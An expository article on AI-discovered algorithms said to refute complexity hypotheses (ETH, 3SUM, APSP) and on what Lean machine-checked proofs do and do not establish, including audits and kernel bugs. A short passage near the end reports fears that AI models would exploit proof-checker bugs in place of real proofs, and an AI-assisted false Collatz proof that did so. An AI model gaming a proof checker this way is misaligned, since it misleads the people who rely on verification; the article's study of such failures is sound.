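Both steps were standard before 2026, so the gain must come from the other two. Spectral replacement is named after the spectrum of a matrix, which is its set of eigenvalues. Rational interpolation recovers a ratio of two polynomials from its values at several points. Three values are generally enough to determine (a + bx)/(1 + cx), which has three unknown coefficients, and the formula then gives its value at any other point. A quantity that is hard to compute directly can therefore be computed from several easier ones.

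Kintali's result is that for every fixed ε > 0, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) time, up to a factor polynomial in the formula's size. That contradicts ETH for every possible c, although the polynomial factor gets larger as ε shrinks. Ryan O'Donnell of Carnegie Mellon published an exposition that uses a weaker bound to keep the argument simple.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed on 27 October. An internal research version of Claude found the algorithm, which also counts solutions. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas are their own and that ChatGPT helped them explore definitions and turn sketches into proofs.

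OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the outside review of its proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis the proof refuted. OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement, according to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), an article in China Science Daily. Impagliazzo told the newspaper that the first version they received was unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication. OpenAI had also checked a slightly weaker bound in Lean.

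### What the refutation leaves standing

The speedup carries over to problems that translate into 3-SAT without many extra variables. One is Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing a given number of points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. The translation uses one variable per point, for whether that point is chosen, and one clause per link.

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. A natural translation records which city follows each one, using about log₂ n variables per city, or n log₂ n in total. With that many variables, OpenAI's running time is about 2^(n √log n log log n). For a million cities and a hidden constant of 1, that is roughly 2^(19n), while the best known algorithm takes about 2ⁿ. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems whose solution must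 be a connected part of a network.

Subset Sum asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. In hard cases the numbers have about n digits each, so writing the additions as clauses takes about n² variables. The best known algorithm takes about 2^(n/2) time.

The refutation does not settle whether P = NP either. ETH implies P ≠ NP, so its failure removes one possible way to prove P ≠ NP, but 3-SAT could still take far more than polynomial time. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that subexponential algorithms for all NP problems would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) time, and that OpenAI's result is not close. He also mentions a small gain for all of NP that Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed. If a Turing machine with several tapes can check a solution in T steps, a deterministic algorithm can solve the problem in time 2 to the power of slightly less than T.

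Most of the bounds derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) survive in a weaker form. After a WIRED headline called decades of research "irrelevant", Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) replied in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), can replace ETH. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed SH in 1990, conjecturing that satisfiability cannot be solved in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time for any ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. The new algorithms don't contradict SH, because the exponent in their running time, n log log n / √log n, eventually exceeds n^c for every c < 1.

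For the travelling salesman problem on points in the plane with straight-line distances, a known reduction turns a formula of size s (variables plus clauses) into a problem with about s² points. An algorithm that solved the problem for n points in 2^(n^0.4) time would therefore solve the formula in about 2^(s^0.8) time, which would contradict the older hypothesis. Under ETH, researchers could rule out anything faster than 2^(√n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. Now, with only the older hypothesis, they can rule out 2^(n^0.499) but not 2^(√n / log n).

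Bounds that depended on a logarithmic factor have weakened more. In the k×k Clique problem, a network has k rows of k points, and the task is to choose one point from each row so that all the chosen points are linked to each other. Trying every choice takes k^k steps, which is 2⁶⁴ when k = 16. Under ETH nobody could reduce the exponent, k log k, by more than a constant factor. The older hypothesis only rules out exponents of k^(1−ε), which leaves room for a much faster algorithm, though none is known. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) finds that the new SAT algorithms help only when very few pairs of rows contain an unlinked pair of points. Szeider has proposed keeping the old bound as a separate hypothesis.

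Another hypothesis close to SETH remains open. It allows any number of clauses of any length, and asserts that no algorithm runs in 2^((1−ε)n) time multiplied by a power of the number of clauses. OpenAI's theorem covers only clauses of a fixed maximum length, and Brunner and colleagues note that there is no suitable version of sparsification for clauses of unlimited length.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

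The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points of a network. The textbook algorithm takes about n³ steps for a network of n points, and before 2026 the best known algorithm was faster by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of n. Similarly, 3SUM algorithms had improved on n² steps by only logarithmic factors.

Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT wrote the paper that refutes both hypotheses. They state that Claude discovered the algorithm and that they then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend it. Claude also checked the main results in Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams take full responsibility for the text.

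Earlier researchers had shown that both problems reduce to a question about triangles. A network has two large groups of N points and a small middle group of D points. The task is to decide, for each pair in a given list, whether some middle point links to both members of the pair, which come from different large groups. If two matrices record the links to the middle group, the answer for a pair is given by one entry of their product. Computing one entry takes D multiplications, so a list of N²/√D pairs takes N²√D. Fast matrix multiplication gives all N² entries at once, but writing them down takes at least N² steps. Neither method takes fewer than N² steps, and many researchers regarded the problem as reliably hard.

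Claude's algorithm computes only the entries on the list. It starts from an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, which computes two small matrix products together using ten multiplications. Applying the identity recursively, as in Strassen's method, breaks the task into a tree of smaller tasks, each of which ends in a single multiplication. Each wanted entry depends on only some of these multiplications, so the algorithm skips the branches that no wanted entry depends on. The wanted entries share enough of the remaining multiplications to bring the total down to about N²/D^0.063.

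The odd exponents come from the reductions. The algorithm takes about n^(3−0.00175) steps to solve an intermediate problem called Exact Triangle, which is to find a triangle whose three links have weights that add up to zero. The reduction from 3SUM keeps half of that saving, giving n^1.9992, and the reduction from APSP keeps a third, giving n^2.9995. Nobody had tried to make these reductions efficient, because proving hardness only required some of the saving to survive.

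Problems equivalent to 3SUM or APSP also became slightly faster to solve. They include finding the edits with the smallest total weight that turn one tree-shaped structure into another, which biologists use to compare RNA molecules. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 17 November 2026) gives a different algorithm for 3SUM that fits on about five pages. It uses the fact that if two numbers have no binary 1s in the same position, adding them combines their 1s. For example, 20 is 10100, 9 is 01001, and their sum, 29, is 11101. The algorithm randomly scrambles the numbers many times until the right pair has this property.

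Chan and colleagues used the same idea to refute another hypothesis, about the minimum time needed to find k numbers that add up to zero. They beat the conjectured minimum for every odd k from 5 upward, a case that Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed as open the month before. The hypothesis has not been refuted for even k from 4 upward.

### Multiplying whole numbers

Schönhage and Strassen conjectured in 1971 that an algorithm could multiply two n-digit binary numbers in O(n log n) single-digit operations. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found one in 2019. Many thought this bound was optimal, but nobody had proved it.

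OpenAI's October release included an algorithm that multiplies integers in O(n (log n)^(1−κ)) steps, where κ = 2^−82. Others soon raised κ to 2^−34 and then to 2^−14.38, or about 1/21,000. Gasarch remarks on the Computational Complexity blog that integer multiplication went from a running time "pretty enough to be optimal" to one too ugly to be optimal, the reverse of what happened with matrix multiplication.

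### No effect on practical computing

For 3SUM, APSP and integer multiplication, the formulas give the input size at which the new algorithm does half the work of the old one. These sizes don't include the effect of the hidden constants, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous" for their algorithms.

| Problem | Old cost | New cost | Input size at which the cost halves |
|---|---|---|---|
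| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | about 10^376 numbers |
| APSP | n³ | n^2.9995 | about 10^602 points |
| Integer multiplication | n log n | n (log n)^(1−κ), κ = 2^−14.38 | about 2^(10^6418) binary digits |

For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

Szeider calculated that the better version of OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, which is in an appendix, stops being an exhaustive search at 2^131071 variables and clauses, or about 10^39,456. For the version in the main text, he found 2^(10^10) variables. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes brute force only above 10^10,000 variables. Anthropic's abstract doesn't include this number, and Szeider's figures are better supported because he published the script that produces them.

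Programs that solve large satisfiability problems in industry use conflict-driven clause learning, which records why a partial assignment failed and avoids repeating the mistake. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) concludes that the refutation probably has not significantly weakened the case for quantum computers. It could have done so because simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one reduces to counting solutions of 3-SAT.

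### How good was the evidence?

Researchers believed these hypotheses mainly because many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. Refuting the hypotheses would also have given faster algorithms for many other problems, and the conjectured running times had simple exponents such as 2 and 3.

Decades of failed attempts at 3SUM turned out to be weak evidence for the hypothesis, because they mainly reflected how hard it was to spot the right combination of existing ideas. Schönhage's identity dates from 1981, and Claude modified an algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with other identities, without success. The method that Chan and colleagues adapted for their five-page solution had been in print since 2010.

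Gasarch counted 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM, and about as many equivalent to APSP, in notes that he wrote about two years earlier and published on Computational Complexity. A fast algorithm for any one of them would have given fast algorithms for the others in its group, so failures on all of them counted against such an algorithm existing. But a proof that a problem was as hard as 3SUM gave researchers a reason to stop looking for a faster algorithm, so the number of problems probably overstated the number of serious attempts. Gasarch found the case for P ≠ NP stronger because a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP, a far larger and more varied class. He had no comparable theorem for 3SUM, APSP or ETH.

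Two earlier results had been warning signs for the 3SUM hypothesis. An algorithm can solve 3SUM with about n log² n simple yes-or-no queries about the numbers, if no other work is counted. And when no three numbers add up to zero, there is a short proof of this that a computer can check in about n^1.5 steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams pointed out that no comparable results existed for satisfiability, and took this as a sign that refuting SETH might require other techniques. OpenAI refuted SETH later the same month. Such signs may help identify weak hypotheses, but a hypothesis without them can still be false.

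A bound that is a simple number may or may not be the true limit. Many researchers expected the matrix exponent to be 2, but it is 9/4. After seeing the upper bound of 2.25, Gasarch wrote that he would think it optimal if nobody improved it within 23 days, and a month after his post OpenAI proved that it was. Researchers had also wrongly trusted a simple number before AI was involved. For the travelling salesman problem with distances that obey the triangle inequality, Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found in 1976 a fast method whose route is at most 1.5 times the shortest. Some researchers thought 1.5 was the limit and tried to prove it. In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan improved it by 10^−36.

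Gasarch notes that of four of his favourite hardness assumptions, three turned out to be false and one, the Unique Games Conjecture, true. That tally probably overstates how often such assumptions fail, since it leaves out the unsettled ones, including P ≠ NP, the binary-vector problem mentioned above and the hypothesis about clauses of unlimited length.

Still, three widely trusted hypotheses were refuted within a month, so a report that another has been refuted should not be dismissed because experts believed the hypothesis. Nor should a claim to beat a record be dismissed because the record's exponent looks natural. The proof has to be checked either way. Claims of tiny improvements deserve the least initial doubt, because the hypotheses ruled out every improvement by a fixed power, however small, while failed attempts mostly showed that large improvements were hard to find. A claim to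 solve 3SUM in n^1.2 steps would be more surprising, but plausible after the best known matrix multiplication exponent fell from 2.371 to 2.25 in two months.

Researchers are already proposing replacements for the old hypotheses. Gasarch suggests assuming that 3SUM needs about n^1.5 steps and APSP about n^2.5, at least until AI gives a faster algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest restricting the old hypotheses to algorithms that avoid algebraic techniques, or assuming that the triangle problem stays hard when its three groups are about the same size, a case that their method does not speed up. The last section of Brunner and colleagues' paper, "Line of Succession", lists weaker hypotheses to use if the Satisfiability Hypothesis fails too.

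## What a machine-checked proof establishes

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the faster 3SUM and shortest-path algorithms, and the matrix multiplication exponent all have proofs in Lean. A Lean proof establishes that a statement follows from certain definitions. A reader can rely on it without following the argument, but still has to check whether the statement means the same as the claim in the paper or the headline.

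### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, definitions, statements and proofs are all code. For example, to prove that every multiple of an even number is even, one first defines m to be even if there is a number r with m = r + r. The theorem statement is that for all m and k, if m is even, then m × k is even. The proof, which Lean stores as an object called a proof term, is a function. It takes m, k, r and a proof that m = r + r, and returns the number r × k with a proof that m × k = r × k + r × k.

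The kernel, a small part of Lean, checks that each piece of the proof term has the required form. Here it would reject a function that returned a proof about a number other than r × k. People and AI models mostly write proofs with tactics, higher-level commands that generate the proof term. The kernel should reject any invalid term that a buggy tactic produces, so a theorem's correctness depends on the kernel, not on the much larger body of code around it.

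The kernel also accepts axioms, which are statements without proofs. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a definition groups related objects together, as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction, related objects become equal.
- `Classical.choice`: from a proof that a collection is not empty, one may take a member of it.

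An author can add other axioms, including false ones. The command `sorry`, which skips a proof, also adds an axiom. Lean can list the axioms any theorem depends on, so both are easy to detect.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and describes increasingly strict checks.

| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
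|---|---|---|
| The file builds without errors | Gaps in the proof itself | Skipped proofs in imported files |
| Lean lists the axioms | Skipped proofs and extra axioms anywhere | Theorems that code inserted without the kernel |
| A separate program replays the stored proofs | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Symbols with changed meanings |
| Comparator | Symbols with changed meanings | A wrong statement in the challenge file, or a fault in the kernel |

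### What Comparator adds

On the Lean community's chat forum, Jason Rute (2025) posted a two-line example of a changed symbol. The first line redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication. The second states that 1 + 0 = 0, which is true under that definition because 1 × 0 = 0. The file built, used no unusual axioms and passed the replay. When Rute printed the theorem, Lean displayed 1 + 0 = 0.

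Comparator prevents this by separating the statement from the proof. The person who wants to be convinced writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with its proof left out. The party with the proof supplies a solution file. According to the tool's documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, the program then works through these steps:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, so that code in the solution cannot tamper with the computer.
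2. It exports the results in a plain format.
3. It checks that the statement, and every definition the statement uses, is the same in both files.
4. It checks that the solution uses only permitted axioms.
5. It runs the whole solution through the kernel again and, if the user wishes, through nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

Rute's file would fail at step 3, because "+" means ordinary addition in the challenge.

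Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in, and Comparator can't evaluate what the solver puts there. In the documentation's example, the solver must determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by supplying a statement S and proving that the hypothesis holds exactly when S does. The intended S is "true" or "false", but a solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and complete the proof in one line.

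### What a person still has to read

Someone has to read the theorem statement and every definition it uses that others have not vetted. The Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles because a statement can be written without a proof.

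Nobody could prove that version, so people would discover the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the statement also required a to be greater than c, it would be trivially true because aⁿ alone would exceed cⁿ, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

For some theorems, a proof is evidence that the definitions are right. The company Axiom recently formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry groups. The definitions take about 5,600 lines, many of them for the list's 26 exceptional groups. According to the Xena Project post, its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully. A wrong entry in the list would probably have made the theorem false, in which case Axiom's system could not have proved it.

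The length of the formal statement a reader has to check varies a great deal. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The statement of OpenAI's October theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function takes nine lines, because Mathlib already defines the function. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the paper proving the theorem has 199 pages.

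### How to state a running time

Lean treats two functions as equal if they give the same output for every input. A slow sorting function and a fast one are therefore equal, so no theorem can assign them different speeds. To state a running time, an author has to describe the programs themselves, with one rule for what a program computes and another for how many steps it takes.

Maier describes how OpenAI's challenge file does this for the matrix exponent. The programs are straight-line programs, which are lists of steps without loops or branches. Each step adds, subtracts or multiplies two values, which can be inputs, constants or results of earlier steps, and counts as one unit. Computing (a + b)(a − b) takes three units.

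Each output must equal the corresponding entry of the matrix product as a polynomial, which is stricter than giving the right answer for every input. In binary arithmetic, for example, x² and x are different polynomials but have the same value at 0 and at 1, so a program that returned x² instead of x would pass every test.

The file then defines the exponent as the infimum of the achievable growth rates, the largest number that none of them falls below. A rate c is achievable if there is a constant C such that, for every n, some program multiplies n×n matrices in at most C·n^c steps. The infimum need not itself be achievable, which matches OpenAI's upper bound of n^(2.25+ε) for every ε above zero.

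This definition allows a different program for each n and does not count the work of finding it. That makes the lower bound stronger, because it covers even programs that nobody knows how to find. It does not weaken the upper bound, because a good program for one fixed size also works on larger matrices by recursion on blocks, so the work of finding it is a constant.

An algorithm for k-SAT has to handle formulas of every length, so OpenAI's Lean theorem about k-SAT uses a machine with a tape and a fixed way of writing formulas on it. The way of writing matters because running time is measured against the length of the input. Checking whether 1,000,003 is prime by trying every divisor up to its square root takes about 1,000 divisions. If the number is written as a row of 1,000,003 marks, this is far fewer steps than it takes to read the input. In decimal, the input has seven digits, and the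 number of divisions grows exponentially with the number of digits.

### Where the Lean theorems differ from the papers

OpenAI's manuscript on the matrix exponent allows programs to divide, but the Lean version does not. This difference does not affect the exponent, by an argument Strassen published in 1973. One can choose fixed input values at which the program never divides by zero, and write each input as its fixed value plus a difference d. A quotient such as 1/(1 − d) then becomes the series 1 + d + d² + d³ + …. One can drop every term beyond degree two, because each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products of two inputs. Calculating with the shortened series takes at most eight additions, subtractions or multiplications for each original step, plus a few for each matrix entry. The number of steps therefore grows by at most a constant factor, which does not change the exponent.

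Suitable fixed values always exist if the field is infinite. They may not exist in binary arithmetic, where x² + x is 0 for both possible values of x. But a program over binary numbers also works over an infinite field that contains them, and the Lean theorem covers every field. The exponent 9/4 therefore holds with division too. This argument does not establish the manuscript's bound for each fixed size, which the Lean proof leaves out.

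For k-SAT, Popular AI compared the manuscript with OpenAI's description of the Lean proof. The exponent in the Lean theorem has (log log n)² where the manuscript's has log log n. With a constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the Lean exponent falls to n/2 at about n = 2^524,000, compared with 2^256 for the manuscript's. The Lean exponent is still eventually smaller than cn for every c > 0, which is enough to refute ETH.

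### An audit, step by step

On 5 December 2026, Go Check Yourself, a website that audits mathematical claims, published an updated audit of OpenAI's proof that the exponent is 9/4. The audit includes five steps that would work for any Lean proof.

1. *Rebuild the proof from pinned sources.* The auditors fixed the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib and ran none of OpenAI's own build scripts. The proof has 592 files with 257,771 lines, and all of it compiled. About two thirds of the code belongs to the lower bound on testing whether the words in a list are distinct. Rebuilding can be demanding. When Anthropic asked the author of the Xena Project post to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

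2. *List the axioms.* The theorem uses the three standard ones and no others, and no part of the proof is skipped.

3. *Replay the proof in a second checker.* Both Lean's official replay tool and nanoda accepted it. The auditors also planted two faults in files of their own, and the checkers rejected both.

4. *Compare the statement with the prose.* The manuscript cites two companion preprints for its theorem on distinct words, but the Lean version proves that step in full. On the other hand, the Lean proof covers only tensor networks, so the auditors had to add their own translation from Boolean circuits.

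5. *Prove that the definitions are not empty.* A theorem that every circuit for some task needs many gates would be trivially true if the formal definition allowed no circuit to do the task. The auditors therefore built a circuit in Lean that tests 2^w words of 2w bits for repeats, for every w from 1 upward. It compares every pair of words, and its size is at most four times the square of the number of input bits. For a million 40-bit words the limit is about 7 × 10¹⁵ gates, far more than a sorting circuit needs, but the step only requires that such a circuit exists.

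The last step revealed a minor exception at w = 0. The list then has no input bits, and every circuit must start from an input, so the definition allows no circuit. This does not affect the lower bound, which concerns only large w.

The theorem that the exponent is 9/4 shows that the definition allows at least one valid program. Lean's library defines the infimum of an empty set of real numbers as 0, so if the definition allowed none, the exponent would be 0.

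### How checking can fail

The most common problem is a formal statement that covers less than the claim. Of about 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, the Xena Project counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves more than this, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it proves the main theorem.

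Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a similar check of the 26 Lean files behind that website's own pages. Six checkers accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. Two files also no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, so an audit has to pin the software versions.

A theorem can pass every automated test even when its definitions make it trivial. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small files. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposed two of these six misleading files, and replaying the proofs exposed one more. The other three passed every automated check, including a second checker, and only reading the definitions revealed the trick.

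Definitions of running time need particular care. A theorem might state that there is a function f that solves 3-SAT and a running time T with T(n) ≤ n². Unless the statement requires T to be the time taken to compute f, the theorem is trivial, because T can be 0 everywhere. Some formal proofs measure running time with a counter that the programmer increases by hand, and if the programmer never increases it, the program has a provable running time of zero. Even an accurate count can leave out most of the work. Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to find the factors of a number N in about log N steps, if adding, multiplying or dividing whole numbers counts as one step however long they are. For an N of practical interest, the numbers become too long for any computer to store. Lean would accept a proof of Shamir's theorem, because the theorem is true in that model.

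The kernel can also have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI help, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1, always leads to 1. The proof exploited a kernel bug that Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). When an author defined certain new types of object, the kernel dropped some of the parameters before checking them. An invalid expression placed there went unnoticed and could be used to prove anything. Lean's developers released a fix three days after Kumar published the proof and one hour after the bug was reported. Comparator was also vulnerable, according to the release notes in *The Lean Language Reference*.

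Nanoda accepted the false proof too, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had fixed the week before. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on the blog Machine Logic, that independent checkers add little. He knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. That is a good argument for a second checker, provided auditors use its latest version.

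Lean's developers have since built stronger checkers. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a single command that replays a proof in Lean's own kernel and, optionally, in four others. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, so it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction unless set theory itself is contradictory or the software that runs it has a bug. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a developer of Lean. Lean's own kernel checked the consistency proof, so con-leche is not entirely independent of that kernel.

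Some people feared that AI models would exploit such bugs instead of writing real proofs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen a model do this unless someone asked it to.

### The record of OpenAI's collection

OpenAI's collection of 722 manuscripts is the largest test of these methods so far. The company withdrew three of them on 7 October 2026, a day after publication. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof. By 10 October the company had repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at the frontier.

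At that point 42 percent of the results had a complete Lean proof. The share was about the same on 25 November, when the collection had grown to 730 manuscripts, according to *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Aaronson now assumes that any proof that comes directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is information to the contrary. He has no patience with critics who use minor differences between the Lean and written versions to deny that AI is solving famous problems. The Xena Project post is more cautious. It says that people should check each formal statement before they cite Lean as evidence, and that nobody has yet done so systematically for many of OpenAI's papers. But its author has no reason to expect those checks to fail.

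Aaronson's assumption has held up well for the results on algorithms. The Lean theorems differ from the manuscripts in the matrix exponent and in k-SAT, but these differences don't change the main conclusions. However, the assumption depends on the companies' track record and does not apply to a Lean file from an unknown source. The false disproof of Collatz also passed two checkers.

Even when the source is trusted, a claim that an algorithm beats a limit depends on the cost model, which is set out in the definitions. Reading them takes little effort for the matrix exponent, since Maier found the challenge file short and readable. If the definitions run to thousands of lines and nobody has read them, the theorem is still proved, but nobody can be sure that it matches the headline claim.

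## Proving that found code gives the right answers

When AlphaEvolve or a similar system finds an algorithm, it usually outputs a table of coefficients or a piece of code, without a Lean proof. Someone then has to show that the algorithm gives the right answer on every input, not just those the evaluator tried. Some of the available checks are stronger than others.

| Check | What passing it establishes | What it can miss |
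|---|---|---|
| Sample tests | The code is right on the chosen inputs | Every other input |
| Random tests with an error bound | A wrong formula would almost certainly have failed | Rare errors in code that the bound does not cover |
| Exhaustive tests | The code is right on every input of the tested sizes | Larger inputs |
| Exact algebraic identity | The formula is right for all inputs | Mistakes in the code that carries out the formula |
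| Formal equivalence proof | The code does the same as a reference program on every input | Mistakes in the reference program or in the model of the machine |

### What testing can establish

Suppose a program doubles a whole number x, halves the result and returns it, and someone proposes a faster program that returns x unchanged. If the computer stores x in 32 bits, the two programs give different answers when x is 2³¹ or more. Doubling x then overflows, so the computer drops the top bit, and halving does not restore it. The faster program would still pass every test that used only numbers below 2³¹.

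Testing every input is a practical way to find errors in a function of one 32-bit number, because there are only about four billion such numbers. But a function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second.

Random tests would also expose this error, because it affects half of all inputs. But if a program gave a wrong answer for only one 32-bit number, a million random tests would miss the error more than 99.9 percent of the time. Random testing therefore supports a claim about all inputs only when a theorem rules out such rare errors.

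For formulas built from additions and multiplications, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the chance that a wrong formula passes a random test. If two different polynomials have degree at most d, and each variable takes a random value from a set of N numbers, the polynomials agree with probability at most d/N. The entries of a matrix product have degree 2, so with a million possible values, a wrong matrix multiplication scheme passes one random test with probability at most two in a million, and three independent tests with probability below 10⁻¹⁷. The arithmetic has to be exact, because rounding errors can hide a difference or create one. In arithmetic modulo 2, each variable has only two possible values, so the bound is 2/2 and gives no assurance. The lemma also does not cover code that branches on its input, since such code need not compute a single polynomial.

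Rūsiņš Freivalds found a randomized way to check a single matrix product rather than the algorithm that computed it. Given matrices A and B and a claimed product C, the check picks a vector x of random 0s and 1s and compares A(Bx) with Cx. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, this takes about three million multiplications, while computing the product by the school method takes a billion. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry in some column. Switching the matching entry of x between 0 and 1 changes A(Bx) − Cx, so at least one of the two choices makes it nonzero. Each round therefore catches a wrong C with probability at least one half, and 20 independent rounds miss it less than once in a million. A program can run this check on every product it computes, but one correct product doesn't show that the next will be correct.

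### Checking a matrix scheme exactly

A non-commutative scheme for 4×4 matrices is a table of numbers. Each multiplication needs 16 numbers to combine the entries of A, 16 to combine the entries of B, and 16 to distribute the product over the entries of the answer. A scheme with 48 multiplications therefore has 2,304 numbers.

Expanding all the products in a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices gives terms such as a₁₂b₂₃. There are 16 × 16 = 256 possible terms, and each has a coefficient in each of the 16 entries of the answer, which makes 4,096 coefficients. The scheme is correct exactly when a specific 64 of them equal 1 and the other 4,032 equal 0. For example, a₁₂b₂₃ must have coefficient 1 in row 1, column 3, and 0 everywhere else.

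Strassen's scheme for 2×2 matrices has 64 such equations, 16 for each entry of the answer. The top left entry is m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, and its four parts expand to

- m₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂
- m₄ = a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁
- −m₅ = −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂
- m₇ = a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂

Five terms appear twice with opposite signs and cancel: a₁₁b₂₂, a₂₂b₁₁, a₂₂b₂₂, a₂₂b₂₁ and a₁₂b₂₂. Nine of the 16 possible terms never appear. The remaining two terms give a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, which is the correct entry.

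In each term, the entry of A comes before the entry of B, as recursion on blocks requires. Tests with ordinary numbers cannot check this order, because a scheme that computed b₁₁a₁₁ instead of a₁₁b₁₁ would pass them all but fail when the entries are matrix blocks.

For 4×4 matrices, a computer can check all the equations in a fraction of a second, since each is a sum of 48 terms. It can also run the scheme on the 256 pairs of matrices in which each matrix has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each pair isolates the product of one entry from each matrix and shows its coefficient in all 16 entries of the result. Passing all 256 tests therefore proves that a scheme of this form is correct.

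Many searches find schemes by numerical optimization, which adjusts the coefficients step by step to reduce the total error in the equations. It typically stops at values like 0.4999997. A tiny error does not show that there is an exact scheme nearby. Suppose the task is to compute f₀g₀ and f₀g₁ + f₁g₀, which takes three multiplications in any exact scheme. An approximate one needs only two:

- p = f₀g₀
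- q = (f₀ + εf₁)(g₀ + εg₁)

Then (q − p)/ε equals f₀g₁ + f₁g₀ + εf₁g₁. With ε = 0.001, every coefficient is right except that of f₁g₁, which is 0.001 instead of 0. Making ε smaller shrinks the error but never removes it, and the factor 1/ε grows. A search that only tracked the error would seem to be converging on a two-multiplication scheme that does not exist.

The coefficients must be exact numbers before the check counts as proof. AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounded them to the nearest integer or half-integer. If any of the 4,096 equations fails after rounding, the scheme is wrong.

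The check must also use the number system in the claim. The 48-multiplication scheme that Novikov and colleagues reported has coefficients that include ½ and the square root of −1, so it must be checked with complex numbers. *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an online catalogue entry, gives a variant by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic that needs no complex coefficients. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme is correct only in arithmetic modulo 2.

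### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A computer can often compare two short programs on all inputs at once, even though most code is not a single algebraic formula. An equivalence checker translates both programs into logical formulas, with one true-or-false variable for each bit, and uses a solver to search for an input on which their results differ. For the doubling program above, the solver would return a number such as 2³¹. If x is always below 2³¹, the solver finds that no such input exists, which proves that the programs agree on every allowed input.

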